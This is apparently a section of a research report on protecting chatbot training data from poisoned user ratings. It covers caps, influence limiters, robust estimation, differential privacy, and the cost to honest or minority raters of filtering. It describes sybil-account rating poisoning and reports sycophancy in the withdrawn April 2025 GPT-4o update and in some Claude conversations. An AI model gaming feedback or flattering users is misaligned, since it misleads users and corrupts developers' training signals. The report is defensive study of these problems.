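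### What a cap does

A per-user cap can limit an attack even if the developer can't tell which ratings are poisoned. Suppose one account supplied all 200 of the poisoned ratings in the training set of 2,000, or 10% of the data. If the developer keeps at most five ratings from each user, and no other account exceeds that limit, the set shrinks to 1,805 ratings and the attacker's share falls to about 0.3%. The number of poisoned ratings also falls, from 200 to five, and this matters more if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share.

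If the attacker spreads the same 200 ratings over 200 sybil accounts, one per account, the cap removes none of them. An attacker who wants P poisoned ratings in the training set under a cap of k needs ⌈P/k⌉ accounts. With a cap of five, 100 poisoned ratings require 20 accounts, which would cost $20 at the illustrative price of $1 per account used for Chatbot Arena. A cap therefore stops a user with one account, but its effectiveness depends on how much obstacles such as login requirements and rate limits hinder opening more.

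The developer also has to choose what period the cap covers and which ratings to keep. A cap of five ratings per update lets one account contribute 25 over five updates, and if training data accumulates, all 25 remain. A lifetime cap avoids this but eventually excludes new ratings from long-term users. If the developer keeps the first five ratings, an attacker who knows this can use all five on one subject. Choosing five at random from everything the account has rated would dilute a few dishonest ratings mixed in with honest ones.

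A cap also discards honest data. If ten of 1,000 honest users give 100 ratings each and the rest give one, a cap of five ratings per user keeps 1,040 of the 1,990 ratings and discards 48%. The loss would be much smaller on a service where heavy users contribute only a small share of the ratings.

A softer version of the cap gives each additional rating from an account less weight. If the first rating counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, 200 ratings have a total weight of about 5.9, while ten have a weight of 2.9. Frequent users keep some extra influence, but an attacker gains little by submitting many ratings from one account. An attacker can still gain a lot by opening more accounts, because the first ratings from 200 accounts have a total weight of 200.

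### False reports to Gmail

Google faced organised false feedback well before chatbots began collecting ratings. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's research on abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them succeeded.

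This is stronger evidence than Tay that people will poison feedback, because the spammers used the feedback button itself and tried repeatedly. They also had an obvious financial motive. It is uncertain whether enough money depends on a chatbot's answers to attract similar groups, although companies that want an AI system to recommend their products might have a financial motive too.

Bursztein's first recommendation is that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. He suggests limiting the number of examples from each user, or giving a user's examples less weight as their number grows. A limit on groups is harder to evade than one on accounts, since 200 accounts behind one internet address would share one limit. But it would also treat everyone at a university as one person, much as the Chatbot Arena test did.

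He also recommends two checks that don't require knowing who sent the feedback. A developer can run the new filter alongside the old one on the same messages and see how many decisions change. They can also keep a "golden dataset" of carefully chosen messages that any new filter must classify correctly before it is released.

Both checks can apply to a chatbot, but less easily. A spam filter makes one decision about each message, so changed decisions are easy to count and interpret. But two versions of a chatbot will word nearly every answer differently even when nothing has gone wrong. A golden dataset of questions catches only the problems the developer thought to test for. It might well include tests for insecure code, but probably not a question about a small company's solvency.

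Bursztein reports from experience that when websites limited how much each account or address could do, demand for fake accounts and hijacked computers grew, and a black market developed to supply them. The price of a fake account therefore depends partly on what other companies do, and one developer has little control over it.

### Influence that has to be earned

A fixed cap gives new users the same limit as users who have been helpful for years. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the influence limiter, which sets a limit that grows with a user's record of helpful contributions. They designed it for recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, and proved a bound on the damage an attacker can do.

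Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a short summary from 2008, explain how it works. Suppose the system is predicting whether Anna will like a film:

1. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each changes the prediction for Anna. The system records the size of every change.
2. If Anna later rates the film herself, the system checks whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards her opinion or away from it. The rater earns credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it.
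3. On the next film, the system limits each rater's influence so that the most damage they could do is their total credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

A new account can do no more damage than its allowance of c/n. To do more, the rater must use up credit earned by improving earlier predictions, so no account's net damage can exceed c/n, and an attacker with n accounts can do at most c in total. If c equals the error of one completely wrong prediction and the developer plans for 1,000 sybil accounts, each new account can do at most a thousandth of that damage. These limits hold however many of the other raters are honest. New accounts also lose the advantage they had under Hao and Duan's rule.

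The protection discards some information from honest newcomers, and the amount lost from each one grows with log(n/c). Suppose every accurate rating raises a person's influence by 10%. A newcomer who starts at a thousandth of full influence needs 73 accurate ratings to reach it, and one who starts at a millionth needs 145. Planning for a thousand times as many sybil accounts only doubles the wait, which is worthwhile on a site where people rate hundreds of films. But most chatbot users would leave long before their 73rd rating, so the developer would ignore nearly everything they said.

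Resnick and Sami also proved that this loss of information is unavoidable. An honest newcomer and a random guesser look the same until both have rated many items, so any system that limits the damage from guessers must also limit the newcomer's influence. If an attacker can create unlimited sybil accounts, a system can stay safe only by discarding all information from genuine raters. Accounts therefore have to be scarce, whatever scoring rule the system uses.

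The bound on damage depends on several conditions that fit film recommendations better than chatbots. The system has to learn the right answer eventually, which happens when Anna rates the film. A chatbot developer would need trusted annotators to provide that answer. The developer would also have to know how much each rating changed the model, but training blends thousands of ratings into one update.

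The theorem also covers only immediate damage. If a false rating distorts later predictions, the limiter doesn't count that against the rater. Resnick and Sami considered this a real threat because recommender systems often use well-known algorithms, so an attacker can predict the later effects. The threat is at least as serious for a model that applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

The limit applies to net damage over all items. As with other weights based on a person's record, someone could build up credit on trivia and use it to distort the feedback on a medical question, unless the developer kept separate credit for each subject or counted some errors as more serious.

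*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* later extended the idea to communities without a common standard of taste. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. Groups with incompatible preferences can therefore coexist, whereas a method that rewards agreement with the majority would penalise the smaller group. The protocol is designed for users deciding whether to deal with one another, so a developer couldn't use it directly to train a single chatbot for everyone.

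### Why grouping ratings by user helps

Enforcing a cap requires knowing which ratings came from the same account, and this information has another use. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied how accurately anyone can estimate a set of probabilities when some sources of data are malicious. Their example was a phone company that learns which words people type, while pranksters try to corrupt its suggestions. The sources could equally be users who rate a chatbot.

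Suppose honest users like 70% of a chatbot's answers, and 5% of users are attackers who want that figure to look lower. If everyone gives one rating and every attacker presses thumbs-down, the share of likes falls from 70% to 66.5%. No single attacker looks unusual, because many honest users also press thumbs-down once.

Now suppose everyone gives 100 ratings. Honest users' totals will vary by chance, but most will like between 61 and 79 of the 100 answers. Attackers who like none now stand out. To blend in, they must like at least about 61, which lowers the overall share of likes by only about half a percentage point. As each user gives more ratings, the share of answers liked varies less from one honest user to another, so attackers can do less damage without being noticed.

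Qiao and Valiant turned this into a limit that holds for every possible method. Let q be the share of malicious users, k the number of ratings from each user, and η the greatest distance between an honest user's probabilities and the ones the developer wants to learn. No method can reliably get the error below

2η + q/√(2k),

even with unlimited users. The error adds up the mistakes in all the probabilities, so estimating 69% likes and 31% dislikes when the truth is 70% and 30% counts as an error of 2%. With 5% of users malicious, the limits are:

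| Ratings per user | Honest users identical (η = 0) | Honest users slightly different (η = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 4.4% |

When honest users are alike, a hundred ratings from each reduce the unavoidable error to a tenth of what it is with one rating each. A difference of 2% between honest users removes most of that gain, because an attacker can pass as someone with slightly different tastes. Real users differ much more than this. Two honest people may like very different shares of the answers they see, because they ask about different things and have different standards.

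Qiao and Valiant also found a method that matches the limit up to a constant factor, but they proved this only when fewer than one user in 900 is malicious. They say a more careful proof could relax this condition slightly. The method needs roughly (n + k)/q² users, where n is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, ten ratings per user and one malicious user in 1,000, that is 12 million users, ignoring constant factors. The running time grows exponentially with n because the method examines every subset of the outcomes. Twenty outcomes have about a million subsets, and 50 have more than a quadrillion.

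Later algorithms are faster. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives one that comes close to the best possible error without examining every subset. A follow-up, *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), treats each batch as one person's contribution to a crowdsourcing project and allows for small differences between honest people.

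None of these results would rule out an attack on a single subject, because they limit only the total error over all outcomes. If a subject accounts for 0.05% of ratings, every rating on it could be false while the overall error stayed at 0.1%.

Grouping also conflicts somewhat with caps, because it works best when the developer can examine many ratings from each user, and a cap lets only a few through. The developer can do both by judging each account on its whole history and then admitting at most five of its ratings to the training set.

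### Differential privacy as a cap

User-level differential privacy is a rule for training a model so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result. It also limits how much any one person can change the result. Compare two training runs that are identical except that one includes everything a certain user supplied and the other includes nothing from that user. For every possible set of outcomes S, the rule requires

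P(S with the user) ≤ e^ε × P(S without the user) + δ,

and the same with the two runs swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If a chatbot would give a certain false answer 5% of the time without the user's data, a budget of 1 means that the user can't raise this above about 13.6%. A budget of 0.1 lowers the limit to 5.5%. This holds however many ratings the user gives and whatever they say.

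To train a model this way, a developer can average each user's contributions to a training update, shrink the average if it exceeds a fixed size, and add random noise to the combined update. Averaging and shrinking cap each user's influence, and the noise hides what remains. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares this method with a simpler one, which protects each record separately and lets each user supply at most k records. Under the simplest analysis, a privacy budget of ε per record becomes kε per user, so with ten records per user, a budget of 0.1 becomes 1.

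The same multiplication applies to sybil accounts. With a budget of 0.1 per account, someone with ten accounts can raise the 5% to 13.6%. With 30 accounts the limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts that person.

The noise also reduces accuracy, because it hides a person's correct answers as well as their lies, so the model learns little from the only user who knows about a subject. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised response, a classic method that reverses some ratings at random before training, works acceptably for single ratings but loses too much accuracy when it has to protect everything a user has rated. With a privacy budget of 1 for a single rating, it keeps 73% of labels correct. If ten ratings have to share that budget, each gets 0.1 and only 52.5% of the labels are correct,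 which makes them as uninformative as those from the laziest trolls in Ilagan's simulations.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more accurate algorithm, but they also prove that some loss is unavoidable at this level of protection. Their guarantee covers the ratings but not the prompts, so against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* it would limit the effect of the false ratings, but not the effect of hundreds of unusual prompts on the same subject.

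## Honest users who get filtered, and honest ratings that still mislead

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are trolls who give wrong ratings. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest users. Out of 10,000 users, it flags 450 trolls and 475 honest users, so about 51% of the people the developer removes are honest. Honest users outnumber trolls 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces many false flags.

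The result depends heavily on how common trolls are:

| Trolls among 10,000 users | Trolls removed | Honest users removed | Honest share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 98% |

A developer seldom knows which row applies. If 5% of users are trolls, the detector would have to flag only about 0.5% of honest users, a tenth of the original rate, to keep honest people to 10% of removals.

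Removal can still be worthwhile. In the 5% case, the share of trolls falls to about 0.6% of the remaining users, and the developer loses only one honest user in 20. If the detector removed honest users at random, the main harm would be a slightly smaller dataset, although some filters in SafetyMix raised the error rate even when there were no trolls to remove. But the detector may remove some kinds of honest users more often than others. Suppose 300 of the 9,500 honest users share an unusual way of writing, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them and about 4% of the rest. It still flags about 475 honest users in total, but 90 of the 300 with the unusual style no longer have any influence on the chatbot.

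### People who disagree

People with minority views are easy to mistake for bad raters, because many filters measure reliability by agreement with other raters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters on two datasets of paid annotators. The datasets' creators had already identified the spammers by combining several quality checks. In one dataset, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work.

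The researchers used each filter to rank people by reliability, then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked people. On the crowdworker survey, no filter separated spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than removing nobody, at any cutoff. This means at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine, because each genuine annotator removed cancels the gain in accuracy from removing one spammer. On the harmful-language data, two filters were more accurate than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of people. Once removals passed about 5%, all the filters moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators.

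Most spammers gave answers that looked ordinary, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Two of the filters failed to catch simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, because these spammers often agreed with the majority. A sincere person with unusual opinions agrees less often, so a filter that scores people by agreement can rank that person below someone who isn't reading the questions.

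Statistical models that infer each rater's reliability have a similar weakness. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. As the two groups disagreed about more items, Dawid and Skene's model and four other methods still recovered the majority's labels, but got more and more of the minority's wrong. The researchers' own model lets the correct label differ between groups. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model.

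That improvement requires several ratings of each item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five ratings per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. At 10%, the model would have needed more than 15, but a response in a private chat usually gets only one.

### Dialects and safety testing

A toxicity classifier can exclude people before anyone looks at their ratings. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In a 2021 study, a popular toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *Dialect vs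 Demographics* (2026) notes that dialect can lead to extra flags even when the text doesn't mention race.

Filtering rules can turn a small bias into a larger loss of data. The filter that Meta released with the BlenderBot 3 data drops a conversation if its classifier flags a single human message. If users write 12 harmless messages per conversation, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of one group's messages and 2% of another's, the filter would discard 11% of the first group's conversations and 22% of the second's.

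The same can happen when a developer checks ratings against a reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on equivalent texts in mainstream English. The models also often gave the African American Language texts lower scores.

Such a gap could make a filter remove honest users of African American Language more often, though Mire and colleagues did not test a user filter. Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of honest ratings in mainstream English and 24% in African American Language, and the developer removes any user when the model disagrees with more than half of their ten ratings. If the model's mistakes are independent, the filter removes 0.6% of honest users in the first group and 1.6% in the second, about two and a half times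 the rate.

Safety testers have a different problem, because their messages really are offensive or dangerous. A tester might ask for instructions to build a weapon, receive them, and give the answer a thumbs-down. A toxicity filter would flag the conversation, but the developer needs that rating. Keeping negative ratings from flagged users, as Meta did when it trained BlenderBot 3x, would keep this one but still discard a thumbs-up for a good refusal.

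### Valid complaints that a model can't predict

Filters that compare ratings with a model's predictions can filter out experts who notice errors that others miss. These filters depend on the model usually recognising a valid complaint. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides evidence on a closely related question.

The researchers started with 500 difficult prompts, such as programming and mathematics problems, and answers from a strong model. A language model then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, with changes such as reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. For each version, it also wrote a complaint explaining how to fix the fault. The researchers added 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out those that reflected only personal taste, such as a request to make a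 pasta recipe vegan.

Two models rewrote the answers, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model then read the complaint and judged whether each rewrite had fixed the problem.

| Source of complaint | Model that rewrote the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
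| Real user | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real user | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The paper also reports a similar gain on planted errors for Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, from 43% to 78%. On a smaller set of planted errors, telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the share fixed to 60% for Qwen3-8B and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash, so even a thumbs-down without an explanation may be useful.

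The judge then compared the two rewrites without seeing the complaint. In some cases, only the rewrite that used the complaint had fixed the problem, so the judge should have preferred it every time. For Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites, the judge preferred it in 55% of 205 cases with planted errors and 34% of 215 cases with real complaints. For Qwen3-8B's rewrites, the figures were 81% and 54%. In the remaining cases, the judge preferred the rewrite that had not fixed the problem or declared a tie.

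Models were also worse at judging corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's rewrites of answers with planted errors, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time if it could have fixed the error unaided, but only 72% of the time if it had needed the complaint to do so.

If a developer kept a complaint only when the judge preferred the corrected answer, the filter would keep about 73 of those 215 real complaints and discard 142. This inference goes beyond the paper, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not filter feedback or train a model on it. Their judge compared two whole answers, which is a different task from predicting a thumbs-down on one. They also did not include deliberately false complaints, so the results don't show how many of those the filter would catch.

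The figures for real complaints are also less certain than those for planted errors. The researchers measured how well automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed agreed with human verdicts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real complaints.

Ju and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used filters that learned from users' own labels or ratings, so the filters could pick up a complaint that many users shared. They would have no pattern to learn from a correction that only one specialist makes. A developer could instead show the checking model the user's explanation and ask whether it is right. This requires a written complaint, and a liar could write one that persuades the model.

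Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dispute an earlier result from Liu and colleagues, who had a model rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or starting from scratch. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred the version that used the criticism in only 19% of comparisons, but in 48% when it could see the criticism. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this kind of evaluation makes feedback look useless. The rise from 19% to 48% partly supports them, although the version written from scratch still did about as well.

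### Sincere praise for bad answers

Even if a filter caught every liar, some honest ratings would still teach a chatbot the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues, for example, found users praising harmful answers. In LMSYS conversations, some of this praise seems to have been meant to encourage the chatbot to carry out a harmful task.

Praise also meant different things in the study's two collections. The prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality in LMSYS, where people came mainly to test models, but the highest in WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every sample, and the rate was about the same whether users praised or criticised the answer, so frustration with refusals explains little of the criticism.

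Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models directly on the praise and criticism. With LMSYS feedback, one model's score on a short benchmark stayed at 6.09, while its score on a harder one fell from 26.0 to 21.3. The other model improved slightly on the short benchmark, from 3.09 to 3.88, and hardly changed on the harder one. These results can't show how much damage the praise for harmful answers did, because training used all the feedback together and the software that identified the feedback made many mistakes.

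Users may also approve of answers that harm only themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could give users false beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements and important personal decisions to the chatbot. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

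In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks of this kind received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. Some people whose conversations appeared in the study later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". An immediate rating would miss that regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could instead reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. For privacy reasons, they could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person from a thumbs-up to a change of mind weeks later.

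### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for flattering users. According to OpenAI, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

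OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

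(1 − w) − 1.5w = 1 − 2.5w.

The candid answer leads by 0.75 when w is 0.1, and the lead disappears when w reaches 0.4. When w is 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, so training favours flattery even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

Removing trolls would not have solved this problem, because honest users can prefer flattery. Suppose 60% of honest users choose the flattering answer, and 5% of all users are trolls who choose at random. Removing the trolls would raise the flattering answer's share of the votes from 59.5% to 60%. A filter based on agreement could make the problem worse by removing honest people who dislike flattery. OpenAI doesn't mention trolls or coordinated ratings in its account.

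The checks before release had a related weakness. They relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also helped to train the model, so that part of the check was not independent. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user results.

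It is unknown how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report a training run without the thumbs signal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release.

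### What is a rating for?

Whether a user who honestly enjoys flattery is a reliable rater depends on the purpose of the rating. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for paid annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise some authority over how the system should behave. Evidence can be about a fact or about what people prefer. Applied to chatbot users, these roles give different answers about whom to filter:

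| Purpose of the rating | Who counts as unreliable |
|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | Someone who often departs from the developer's standards |
| Provide evidence about a fact | Someone who is often wrong, however sincere |
| Provide evidence about preferences | Someone who doesn't report their own view |
| Give the public a say | Someone who isn't entitled to the vote, such as a person using a second account |

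A nurse might give a thumbs-down to a popular answer because it recommends the wrong dose. The nurse may be the most valuable rater in the data if ratings are used to judge whether answers are correct, but is just one dissatisfied user among many if they are used to measure preferences. Ratings from people who enjoy flattery accurately reflect their taste but are a poor measure of answer quality.

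Developers have differed on whether to filter paid annotators by agreement. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers said they were training InstructGPT on their own preferences, and they usually rejected annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers that year let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few for very poor work.

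Treating ratings as preferences protects dissenters. If the developer wants to know the range of people's opinions, disagreement is part of what the ratings should capture, and removing outliers distorts the result. Coyne warns that such removals can erase a minority's preferences. Lowering a user's weight each time they disagree with others can have a similar effect.

Ratings from a public chatbot are a poor opinion poll because users choose whether to rate, and most don't. Coyne argues that annotators have some claim to authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to give them that role. Keeping every honest rating avoids one source of bias, but people who enjoy giving feedback remain overrepresented.

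A developer who treats ratings as evidence of quality can reject praise for a false or dangerous answer. The objection is that the developer then decides what is good for people who may disagree. Coyne acknowledges that developers who rely on their own judgement risk elitism and paternalism, but notes that this approach makes clear who is responsible for harm.

Coyne recommends choosing the role of ratings according to the question. Expert evidence suits a drug dose, community standards suit offensiveness, and a representative group should decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. Developers could largely settle matters of style themselves. Coyne leaves open how to weigh these judgements when they conflict, and whether confusion about the role of ratings helps explain chatbots' flattery. A single thumbs button makes these judgements hard to separate, because a thumbs-down could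 refer to the dose, the tone or the politics.

### Privacy and ways to correct mistakes

Judging a user fairly takes a long record, which can reveal a lot about the person. Frequent disagreement on political questions may reveal their opinions, and a separate trust score for medical questions may show that they often ask about an illness. Ivey and colleagues need to know each annotator's group to separate real disagreement from careless answers. They acknowledge that their method could lead to more personal data being collected, but they think the benefits outweigh that risk. Inferring groups from people's ratings might make a questionnaire unnecessary, but the researchers did not test this, and an inferred group can be sensitive too.

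A developer can track how often a model disputes someone's ratings by keeping only two running totals, the number of ratings and the number in dispute. Multiplying both totals by 0.9 every month would reduce the weight of a year-old rating to 28%, so an old mistake would gradually stop mattering. But if the developer deletes the conversations and keeps only the totals, nobody can later check whether the disputed ratings were right.

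Human review can correct some of the detector's mistakes. In the opening example, suppose reviewers clear 80% of the 475 honest users whom the detector flagged, and mistakenly clear 10% of the 450 trolls. The developer then removes 95 honest users and 405 trolls, so honest users' share of removals falls from 51% to 19%. But reviewers have to read private conversations to do this, and they bring their own biases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

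Appeals help only if users know that the developer is ignoring their ratings. Removing someone's ratings from the training data has no visible effect on their account, so an honest user wouldn't know to appeal. Notifying removed users would also alert trolls that it's time to open a new account, and trolls can appeal too. The developer can avoid both problems by reviewing a sample of removed users without waiting for appeals, but then those users can't argue their case.

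Fleisig and colleagues recommend using more than people's answers to identify spammers, such as how long they spend on a task or how they respond to test questions with known answers. Time is easier to use in an ordinary chat because test questions would interrupt the conversation. A thumbs-up that arrives before anyone could have read the answer is suspicious regardless of the person's opinions.

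Developers can audit a filter only if they keep some of what it removes, and researchers often haven't. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had both responses from known spammers and several people's answers to each question. A developer who removed 925 users could have people examine a random 200 of them and estimate the share who were honest to within about seven percentage points. An audit could also compare removal rates across dialects and subjects, and compare a model trained with the removed ratings to one trained without them. Comparing the models matters because, in SafetyMix, a filter that removed only trolls still made the final classifier worse.
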